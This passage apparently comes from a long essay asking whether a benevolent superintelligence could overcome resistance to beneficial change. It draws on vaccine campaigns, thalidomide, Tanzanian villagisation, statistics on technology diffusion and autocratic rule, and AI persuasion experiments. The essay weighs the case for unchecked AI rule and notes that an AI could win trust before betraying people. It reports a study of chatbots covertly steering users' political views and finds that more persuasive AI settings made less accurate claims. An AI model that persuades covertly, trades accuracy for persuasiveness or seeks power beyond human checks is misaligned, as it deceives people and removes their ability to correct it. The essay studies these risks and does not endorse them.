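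But some vaccination teams used force. Paul Greenough's *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995) draws on the recollections of American epidemiologists who worked in India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975. The Americans pressured local health officials and joined raids in which teams surrounded houses and vaccinated people who struggled. Lawrence Brilliant, one of the Americans in India, later described a night raid on a family in Bihar. The head of the household, who believed that only God could decide who fell ill, fought until the team held him down. Afterwards he offered his attackers food from his garden, since he had done his duty by resisting and they were now his guests.

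India recorded about 188,000 smallpox cases and 31,000 deaths in 1974, so vaccination teams had strong reasons to hurry, but it is much less clear that they needed to use force. Most people accepted the vaccine, and a team could often protect a village by vaccinating everyone around a family that refused. But eradication fails if even one chain of infection survives, so the last holdouts may have mattered out of proportion to their number. Greenough warned that coercion leaves resentment which can harm the next vaccination campaign. That is plausible but hard to measure in India, because the government also forced sterilisation on millions of people in the same decade.

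A benevolent AI would have had to end smallpox without the vaccination raids. That might have taken longer, and people would have died during the extra months. Nobody knows whether the difference would have been large.

### Where the months went with COVID-19 vaccines

Moderna's vaccine took 49 weeks from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in the United States:

| Stage | Dates | Time |
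|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11–13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| Making and testing a first batch, preparing the trial | 13 January – 16 March | 9 weeks |
| Early trials and preparation for the large one | 16 March – 27 July | 19 weeks |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 27 July – 16 November | 16 weeks |
| Application, review and authorisation | 16 November – 18 December | 4½ weeks |

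Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took two days because scientists had already spent decades on mRNA and years on related coronaviruses. A superintelligence that designed it in a second would have saved only those two days. The final review took about 9% of the time, though roughly 2,500 Americans a day were dying of the disease in December 2020.

The trials took most of the year, for both physical and human reasons. About 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. The first result rested on 95 infections, 90 of them in the placebo group. The trials also took longer because the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose, and because Moderna slowed recruitment in September to enrol more volunteers from minority groups.

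Researchers could have learned sooner whether COVID-19 vaccines worked by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers in *challenge trials*. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part, but Britain did not begin a challenge trial until March 2021, and it studied only the infection itself. A superintelligence might have argued successfully for earlier trials, but they would have revealed little about rare side effects or about frail people, whom no ethics committee would have let researchers infect.

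Companies made COVID-19 vaccines while trials were still under way because governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If the companies had waited for the results before building capacity, the first year's supply would have been far smaller. Doses were still scarce, and rich countries bought most of them. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in that first year. It also estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if supplies had met the international target of covering 20% of the population.

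Some people refused COVID-19 vaccines even where doses were plentiful. The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health research organisation, estimated in April 2022 that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 adult deaths in the United States since June 2021.

### Polio and the Kano boycott

In 1988 the world's governments resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing about 350,000 children a year. By 2003 wild polio survived in only six countries. That summer political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria halted vaccination, saying that Western powers had contaminated the vaccine to make Muslim girls infertile. Most states soon resumed vaccination, but Kano refused for eleven months.

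The suspicion stemmed partly from Pfizer's 1996 Trovan trial in Kano, over which families there were still suing the company. Many northerners also resented the southern president who had just won re-election, which deepened the suspicion. Foreign experts' assurances that the vaccine was safe did little to ease it.

Kano's leaders dropped their opposition in July 2004, after their own representatives took part in tests and the state found a supplier it trusted, in Indonesia, a largely Muslim country. Nigeria's recorded cases rose from 355 in 2003 to 782 in 2004 and 1,122 in 2006. The virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it, and containing those outbreaks cost more than $500 million.

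An AI adviser might have suggested joint testing and a Muslim supplier in the first week, but the governor would still have had to listen, and both sides would have had to agree on a laboratory. Settling the dispute would probably have taken some months anyway, because people who suspect a plot do not stop suspecting it as soon as someone proposes a fair test.

Nigeria's last case of wild polio was in 2016. The virus now survives only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which reported 99 cases in 2024 and fewer than half as many in 2025. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set back eradication in Pakistan by using a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in 2011 to look for Osama bin Laden. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated that after the story came out, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39% in districts with more support for Islamist parties, relative to other districts.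 This is good evidence that even somebody who cares only about results can have reason not to lie. But the ruse did its damage because people found out, and a superintelligence might deceive people without being discovered.

### Thalidomide and a request for more data

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. The law then let the company start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, thought the safety data were poor and sent it back. After reading a British doctor's letter linking the drug to nerve damage, she asked the company about that risk and about the drug's safety in pregnancy. She kept asking even though the company complained to her superiors and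 contacted the agency about 50 times.

In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia reported that thalidomide was causing severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or malformed limbs and other injuries. The United States had 17 known cases, some of them from samples the company had given to doctors.

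Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. She delayed it for another reason, and during the delay the defects came to light elsewhere. An AI that answered all her questions within a day might have won approval before anyone noticed the pattern. A superintelligence might have foreseen the defects from the drug's chemistry, but perhaps not with the data available in 1960. Thalidomide does not cause the same defects in rats, and scientists did not identify the main protein it acts on in the embryo until 2010.

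The scandal also led to a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the law more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients without making the remaining ones noticeably better. Other economists have replied that the decline began before the law and happened in other countries too. If Peltzman was even partly right, the refusal that spared thousands of children also led to rules that have delayed useful medicines.

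### Villages by order

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted scattered farming families to live together in villages where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. At first he insisted that moving be voluntary. Few families moved, and in 1973 he made it compulsory. Over the next three years officials and soldiers moved at least five million people, sometimes burning their old houses to stop them from returning.

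The political scientist James Scott analyses the campaign in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Planners had laid out many villages in straight lines along roads, where officials could easily reach them. Farmers now lived far from their fields and could not guard their crops from animals or use what they knew about particular plots. Harvests fell and Tanzania had to import large amounts of food, though drought also contributed. Many families gradually returned to their land when the pressure eased.

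Scott argues that the worst state-made disasters combine a simplified official picture of society, great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He considers Nyerere's campaign mild compared with Soviet collectivisation, and accepts that its aims were kind. The campaign brought schools and clinics to many people. But Tanzania was a one-party state, and farmers who could see that a site had no water could not stop the move.

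A superintelligence would probably have noticed the missing water. It could also have asked every family about its fields, which Nyerere's officials had neither the time nor much desire to do. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about how well an AI could plan, but better evidence of how compulsion can remove a warning signal. While moving was voluntary, the government could see from the farmers' refusal that something was wrong with the plan. By forcing them to move, it lost this information when it needed it most.

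### Whether individual choices yield and collective ones hold

Amodei's claim that technologies stall mainly when they need a collective decision fits several of these cases. The sharpest comparison is between two genetically modified crops in the Philippines, corn and Golden Rice. Farmers planted 10,769 hectares of the corn two decades ago and 741,000 hectares by February 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), but Golden Rice did not spread. After the corn got its permit in 2002, each farmer could decide for himself whether to plant it. Farmers also had a reason to, since the corn resists insects and raises their income, whereas the benefit of Golden Rice goes to whoever eats it.

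Consumers do not seem to be the main obstacle to Golden Rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a survey of 333 Filipino adults, whose willingness to eat Golden Rice depended mostly on reliable information and on whether they expected to find it in shops. The survey does not suggest a mass refusal, though stated intentions are weak evidence of what people would buy.

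The vaccine campaigns fit the claim less well. Governments decided quickly on COVID-19 vaccines, but millions of people then refused them, and many died of the disease as a result. In India, the last obstacles to ending smallpox were often single families that refused vaccination. The harm from individual refusal depends on the technology. If one person in ten refuses a headache pill, the other nine lose nothing, but if one parent in ten refuses the polio vaccine, the virus may keep circulating.

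Collective decisions can stay fixed for decades and then change in a day, as when Kano's government resumed vaccination or the Austrian court approved a steam railway. The new decision can also be reversed, as when Golden Rice lost its permit after less than three years. Individual choices usually change more gradually, and no single court can reverse all of them at once. So Amodei's distinction seems more useful for predicting how resistance ends than how long it lasts.

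### How resistance ended

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, looked for patterns across almost 600 years of such disputes in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He concluded that people mostly resist the loss of income, identity or a way of life, not novelty itself. Opposition is fiercest when people think a small group will get the benefits while everyone else bears the risks. MASIPAG's complaint about corporate seeds fits this pattern closely.

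Juma also found that people who fear for their income often argue about health. American dairy farmers, for example, denounced margarine as unwholesome. Congress taxed it from 1886, and several states required sellers to dye it pink. The federal tax lasted until 1950, although margarine was cheap and poor families wanted it. A small organised group thus hindered an ordinary consumer product for 64 years. This is a harder case for Amodei than nuclear power, because shoppers could each decide whether to buy margarine once the law let them.

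Musicians had a similar grievance against recorded music, which was taking their jobs in theatres and on the radio. In 1942 the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records. It won after 27 months, when the last big record companies agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. The companies kept the new technology, and the musicians who had lost work to it got a share of the proceeds. A superintelligence that was good at designing such bargains might settle more disputes like the one over margarine this way. But the record companies could afford to pay because records were profitable, and the union could make its members keep the agreement. Neither condition held for the parents who distrusted the polio vaccine.

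Money played little part in ending resistance in several of the other cases. Kano ended its polio vaccine boycott only after a test that the doubters had helped to run. Russia abolished serfdom only after losing the Crimean War, and the governments that hesitated over smallpox eradication had to be shown that it could work. A superintelligence could supply demonstrations and fair tests faster than people did.

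### The cases nobody remembers

Famous stories of resistance are a biased sample. A good idea that is blocked in one place is usually adopted elsewhere, which makes the loss visible, while a blocked bad idea leaves little to write about. In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast with hydrogen bombs. The Inupiat people of nearby Point Hope objected, biologists supported them, and the commission shelved the plan in 1962. Far fewer people have heard of this than of Golden Rice. The US decision to withhold approval of thalidomide is famous only because other countries approved the drug and it caused birth defects there.

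Suppose reformers propose 20 good changes and 80 harmful ones, and a cautious committee blocks 10 of the good ones and 72 of the harmful ones. If historians later notice all of the good changes it blocked but hardly any of the harmful ones, they will conclude that committees mostly obstruct progress, although this committee did far more good than harm, assuming the changes were of similar importance.

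The same committee would do much worse if the proposals were better. If a superintelligence made 100 proposals and 99 of them were good, the committee would block about 50 good changes to stop one harmful one. Caution that makes sense with human reformers could therefore prevent a lot of good when the reformer is a benevolent superintelligence. But until the committee knew that the proposals came from such an AI, it would be right to treat them like anyone else's.

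None of the reformers in these cases was superintelligent, and it is not obvious whether a superintelligence would have had more success. Potrykus was a plant scientist with little experience of politics, and the WHO's envoys to Kano had never met most of the people they needed to convince. An AI with far more skill and patience might have done better in both cases, but it might also have met more suspicion than any of them did. MASIPAG distrusts a rice developed by a public institute, and it would have a further reason to distrust one designed by an AI.

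## Statistical studies of adoption and of rule with few checks

Statistical studies are less biased toward famous cases because they include every country with usable records. Some measure how long useful technologies take to spread, which matters for an AI that works within the law. Others test whether countries do better when their rulers face fewer checks, and these are relevant if the AI itself rules.

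### How long technologies take to arrive

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they report that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. According to their 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. A technology invented ten years later than another spread 4.3 years faster on average, and this acceleration began long before computers.

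These lags are estimates from a model, because nobody recorded when each country first used each technology. Use of a new technology usually grows fast and then levels off, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from the bend in the curve. Their method dates the adoption of merchant steamships and motorships to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They dropped nearly a third of cases because the method put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

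A 2026 update from the World Intellectual Property Organization covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average adoption lag of 41 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, report averages from 119 years for steamships and motorships down to two years for 4G mobile networks. Solar power took 56 years. Heart surgery took 13 years and liver transplants 19, though only 16 to 19 countries had good enough data. Adoption may have sped up less than these figures suggest, because the data end in 2023. 4G dates from 2009, so a country that will need 30 years to get it can't be in the sample yet.

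After a technology arrives in a country, it also has to spread. The malaria vaccine, for example, has reached Nigeria but not most of its states. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as rich countries do. Mobile networks seem to be an exception, but those figures count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

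In Comin and Hobijn's draft, differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in these lags, and lasting differences between countries for 18%. The method could not divide another 11% between the two, and 17% remained unexplained. Fink and colleagues found a similar pattern. The country share reflects income, geography and much else besides national politics. In an earlier study of 21 countries, Comin and Hobijn traced the lags largely to poor education and a lack of openness to trade, although trade policy is itself political. Lasting political differences between countries therefore probably explain less than a fifth of the variation, and less than a third even if the undivided 11% is counted as country differences.

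But some political resistance would not show up in the country share. If people worldwide opposed a technology, the method would attribute the delay to the technology. A dispute in one country over one technology, such as the Philippine lawsuit over Golden Rice, would fall into the unexplained part.

The large share due to technologies is mildly encouraging for a benevolent AI, which could design things that spread easily, such as a vaccine that needs one dose and no refrigerator. However, the adoption studies can't show whether politics ever permanently stops a useful technology. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that rich and poor countries had widely adopted. A technology that every government had banned would not be on the list, so the averages only measure delays among technologies that eventually succeeded.

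### What lobbies and legislatures do

Comin and Hobijn tried to isolate the effect of politics in a second study, of 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries. Nobody has good records of lobbying, so they looked for indirect evidence of it. Producers of an old technology have the most reason to lobby when the new one is only moderately better, because a regulation can then keep customers from switching. If lobbying matters, political institutions should affect the adoption of new technologies that have a close older rival more than the adoption of those that don't.

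Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies with a close rival, such as cars and telephones, spread more slowly under military governments and faster in countries that were more democratic or had effective courts. In a 2006 revision, they calculated that lobbying accounted for about 50% of the variation in the use of such technologies, after removing differences between technologies and periods.

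This figure is much larger than the 18% above, but it measures how much a few industrial countries used certain technologies, rather than when 166 countries adopted them. It also rests on the assumption that lobbying is the only reason institutions matter more for technologies with close rivals. When Comin and Hobijn allowed for other lasting differences between countries, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half, and in one version they were no longer statistically significant.

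One result that held up better is that legislatures with more freedom to act slowed the adoption of technologies that had close rivals. Comin and Hobijn argue that an independent legislature can more easily sell protection to an old industry because no higher authority stops it. So a veto can also speed up progress if it belongs to a court or president who can strike down such protection. An AI trying to get useful technologies adopted would need to know which checks were blocking them and which were blocking their opponents.

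The study also lends some support to Shulman's view that very large gains overcome resistance. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, and in Comin and Hobijn's model nobody gains by lobbying against an improvement that big. But the model treats a political barrier as an extra cost that a good enough product can absorb, and an outright ban doesn't work that way. Comin and Hobijn also assume that no barrier lasts forever, so their model can't be evidence for that claim.

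### Leaders who died in office

Some people think a good ruler could do far more without a parliament or courts in the way. The columnist Thomas Friedman, quoted in ProMarket (2018), wrote that a reasonably enlightened one-party government like China's can "just impose" difficult but important policies. This is hard to test by comparing growth under different rulers, because the economy also affects who rules, as voters and generals tend to remove leaders when times are bad.

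Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a national leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. The timing of these deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

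Growth always fluctuates, so they asked whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance of 2 × 6² ÷ 5, or 14.4. The actual variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, half of this excess comes from the old leader and half from the new one. The standard deviation of one leader's effect is therefore the square root of 2.25, or 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. That is roughly the gap between an average leader and one who is better than five out of six.

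For autocrats, the figure was 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. As a check, they moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years, and the unusual changes in growth disappeared.

The difference most likely arises because democratic leaders face more veto points, such as legislatures and courts. Jones and Olken also found that autocrats had strong effects in countries without political parties, but found no effect in countries that had them. But the test would miss a democratic leader's influence if the successor was similar, as a deputy from the same party often is.

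Jones and Olken found no effect of leaders, on average, in the poorest countries. They speculate that states there were too weak for rulers to change much. An AI that took over a country with few clinics, roads or trained officials might have the same trouble at first, even if nobody resisted it.

After the deaths, growth was about as likely to rise as to fall, and the average change was close to zero. The study therefore suggests that removing checks makes the ruler's quality matter more, but it gives no reason to expect an unchecked ruler picked at random to do better.

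### Miracles, disasters and luck

The economist William Easterly doubts that autocrats deserve even the credit that Jones and Olken's results seem to give them. His *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011) starts from earlier findings that autocracies and democracies grow at similar rates on average, but that growth varies much more among autocracies. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term* (2025) calls this "autocratic gamble" one of the most firmly established facts in the field.

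Because growth varies more under autocrats, most growth miracles happen under them, and so do most disasters. Suppose that six of 60 autocracies have an economic miracle and six collapse, while one of 40 democracies has a miracle and none collapse. Someone who studies only the miracles will find that six of the seven happened under autocrats. But an autocracy has only a one-in-ten chance of a miracle, and the same chance of a collapse.

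Easterly also argues that much of the difference between good and bad autocrats is luck. If growth varies randomly by 5 points a year, a leader who serves four years will typically average 2.5 points above or below her true level by chance. Using Jones and Olken's list of leaders, he found that autocrats' average growth rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. In a simulation where leaders had no effect, the standard deviation was still 2.9. Growth also varied more within autocrats' terms than between autocrats, which is hard to explain if each ruler is steadily good or bad.

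His results are mixed. When he used only countries with complete records, the standard deviation between autocrats was 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 in the simulation, so luck alone could not explain the variation. He accepts that leaders have some effect, but thinks the effect Jones and Olken found is too small and short-lived to explain decades of rapid growth.

He considers the data more consistent with another explanation, that democracies cope better with outside shocks, such as a fall in the price of a country's main export. Even this is uncertain, because autocracies also tend to be poorer, more prone to war and more dependent on commodities. Once he allowed for such factors, autocracy no longer reliably predicted more volatile growth.

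Nine years later, Easterly and Steven Pennings of the World Bank tried to identify which leaders had been good or bad for growth. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), they examined 650 leaders who had served at least three years and could distinguish only about 45 from average. Autocrats were no more likely to stand out than democratic leaders. The best estimate of a leader's contribution was about a sixth of the difference between growth in office and normal growth, so a leader whose country grew 6 percentage points faster than normal would get credit for about one. The leader with the largest significant positive effect was Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, who repeatedly won competitive elections.

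The evidence may be even less favourable to autocrats. The blog post *against benevolent dictators* (2019) quotes research which found that autocrats who lowered growth were more common than chance would predict, while those who raised it were not. The few successful ones had mostly taken over economies that were already growing fast. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) links slower growth to autocracies built around one person rather than run by an institution such as a party. A single AI ruler would seem closer to the personal kind.

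### Whether democracy raises growth

A later study seriously challenges Easterly's claim that the two systems grow equally fast on average. Using data from 1960 to 2010, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* that becoming democratic eventually raises a country's GDP per person about 20% above what it would otherwise have been. They expect most of the gain within about 30 years. Over those 30 years, that is roughly 0.6 percentage points of extra growth a year, close to what Cowen expects from AI.

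The main difficulty is that countries often become democratic after an economic crisis. Economies tend to recover from crises anyway, and a careless study would credit the recovery to democracy. To avoid this, Acemoglu and colleagues took account of each country's GDP in the previous four years, along with its permanent characteristics and worldwide trends. In simplified form, their equation is

y(t) = θD + γ₁y(t−1) + γ₂y(t−2) + γ₃y(t−3) + γ₄y(t−4) + other terms

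Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. The coefficient θ is the immediate effect of democracy, and the γ terms measure how strongly past GDP affects current GDP. Because each year's gain also raises GDP in later years, the long-run effect is θ ÷ (1 − γ₁ − γ₂ − γ₃ − γ₄).

Acemoglu and colleagues confirmed the result in two other ways. First, they compared countries that became democratic with countries whose recent GDP had made them about equally likely to do so. Second, they used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so changes in neighbouring countries help predict a transition for reasons outside the country's own economy. In an earlier version of the paper, they suggested that democracy works partly by encouraging economic reforms and improving public services, both of which checks supposedly obstruct.

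However, the long-run figure is sensitive to small errors. In one re-estimate in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics* (2019), the immediate effect is 1.89% and the long-run effect is 16%, which implies that the γ terms add up to about 0.88. With the same immediate effect, a total of 0.91 would give a long-run effect of 21%, and a total of 0.85 would give less than 13%. Correcting for a known statistical bias raised the paper's own long-run estimates to as much as 26%.

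A more serious criticism concerns the assumption that every country's economy responds to democracy in the same way and would otherwise have followed the same trend. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) relaxes this assumption. The immediate effect stays about the same size but becomes less certain, and it is no longer statistically significant among the countries that switched between systems. The long-run effect gets smaller. So democracy may well raise growth, but 20% looks like an optimistic estimate.

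Even if the true effect were zero, these studies would be evidence against the idea that checks greatly slow economic growth. If checks did, growth should tend to slow when countries become democratic, and none of these estimates shows that.

### An AI in the ruler's place

A defender of rule by AI could accept all of this but reply that it is about human autocrats, who differ in ability and motive, and many of whom got power by being ruthless. A benevolent superintelligence is assumed to be both able and well-meaning. On Jones and Olken's figures, an autocrat two standard deviations better than average would add about 4 points of growth a year, which after 20 years would make incomes more than twice as high as under an average autocrat. A superintelligence might do better still, but statistics about human rulers can't show how much better.

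The reply is sound, but it assumes that people know which kind of AI they have. Easterly and Pennings found that people can rarely tell from growth figures which human leaders were good, even decades later. If growth varies randomly by 5 percentage points a year, the effect of a leader who adds 1.5 points would take about 44 years to stand out clearly. An AI that added 5 points a year could prove its competence in about four years. But growth would not prove that its motives were good, since an AI that wanted to gain people's trust before betraying them would also have reason to make them rich.

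Autocrats also get bad information, even when they mean well. Subordinates who fear a ruler hide failures from him, and officials who must meet a target may invent the numbers. A superintelligence could rely less on subordinates by questioning citizens directly and replacing many officials with copies of itself. But citizens might tell an all-powerful AI what they thought it wanted to hear, and copies that shared a mistaken belief would be poor at catching the error.

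Benevolence also does not provide outside correction. A court or an election may stop a democratic leader's mistake before the damage grows. An unchecked AI would have to notice its own mistakes, and it might be slowest to notice a mistake about what is good for people, because it would judge the results by the same mistaken standard. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than an autocrat, but each could do more harm because it would be carried out so effectively. The AI could reduce this risk by leaving some body with the power to stop it, but it would then face some of the delays that unchecked rule was supposed to remove.

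These studies also use a narrow measure of success, GDP per person. It does not show whether a ruler jailed his critics, and it barely reflects whether a village agreed to move. The autocrats with the best growth figures may have caused harm that the figures leave out, and an AI that used the same figures to decide how to rule would overlook that harm too.

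## Experiments on persuasion and agreement

An AI that works within the law needs to persuade people to agree with it, and researchers can already test part of that ability. Since 2024 they have had chatbots argue with paid participants about politics, conspiracy theories and charity. None of these chatbots is superintelligent, so their failures are weaker evidence about a superintelligence than their successes are.

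### Nine minutes of argument

The largest experiments so far come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes in which the model argued for it. On average, agreement rose by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

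The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual claims. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one simply told to persuade, and this instruction worked better than storytelling or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Differences in training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points.

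The more persuasive settings were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

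### Against champion debaters

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted views by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by about four points.

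The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to a debater's length and speed. It normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed, so these models seem to win by saying more. A superintelligence might also find better arguments, and a speed limit could not remove that advantage.

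Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. An AI that persuaded voters in spring would have to talk to many of them again before an autumn election.

### From opinions to actions

Changing a survey answer commits a person to nothing, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, some participants talked to an AI about the petition and others talked to one about a neutral topic. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

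However, the settings that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. This suggests that AI could help with the problem Olson described, in which a large public loses to a small lobby because few of its members bother to act. There is less reason to think that AI could get opponents to act against their earlier views.

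Signing a petition is also easy, and the researchers say that more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated, still needs testing. An AI could plausibly persuade many parents whose children missed the fourth dose of malaria vaccine to go back for it, since most of them already wanted it, but they would still need money for the bus fare.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters in three US states used a chatbot for their own purposes. After four weeks, the researchers divided them into three groups for another eight:

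- One group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one open argument about basic income at the end.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot and had no such argument.

If the survey answers had been votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the single open argument would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points, and the eight weeks of quiet persuasion by one point. The one-point shift was too small to distinguish from zero, but a more sensitive measure of opinion did detect a small effect from the quiet persuasion.

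The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade users about basic income. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Brief mentions also did little to persuade users who saw them. Even so, users in the quiet group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

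A benevolent AI would probably consider hidden persuasion deceptive and avoid it. But an AI that persuades openly needs people to talk to it, and few people seek out political conversation. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

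Suppose 45% of voters support a reform and 55% oppose it. If one opponent in ten agrees to an open argument with an AI, and 21% of those change sides, support rises by only 1.2 points and the reform fails. To reach 50%, the AI would have to talk to about 43% of opponents shortly before the vote.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns in the midterms were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. This shows that campaigns want the tool, but measuring how many votes it wins would take a randomised trial.

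### Arguing with believers in conspiracies

Much of the hope that AI could correct false beliefs goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study's experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute that evidence, while a control group discussed something else with it. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in another. A follow-up two months after the first experiment found no sign that the effect had faded.

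*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the study. As Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the public data contained errors and the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. So the main finding looks fairly solid.

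This is relevant to cases like the Kano boycott, where people believed the polio vaccine was part of a plot. In the 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by about 12 points. An AI can answer each parent's particular suspicion, which a leaflet can't do. But the conversations worked best on people who trusted AI and institutions, and the lack of that trust was the main problem in Kano. The participants had also volunteered to talk to an AI, which many suspicious parents might not do.

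It is unclear why these beliefs stayed changed for two months when most of the AI's effect on political opinions disappeared within a year. The later political study had a longer gap before its follow-up, which may explain some of the difference. A person who learns that a piece of evidence was false may also have less reason to change back than someone who has heard one side of an argument about taxes.

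### A mediator that drafts the agreement

Besides persuading people of its own view, an AI might help them agree with each other. In the early 2000s, Americans began to worry that the rules for allocating donated kidneys were unfair. Patients, doctors and other experts worked out new rules that were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. Tessler, Evans and colleagues use this example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) to ask whether AI could speed up public consultation.

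Several of them had worked on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members rank them, criticise the winner and receive revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes.

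In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the mediator with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. Perhaps more importantly, disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation but not after unmediated discussion. The mediator's first drafts reflected minority views roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and its revisions gave those views somewhat more weight.

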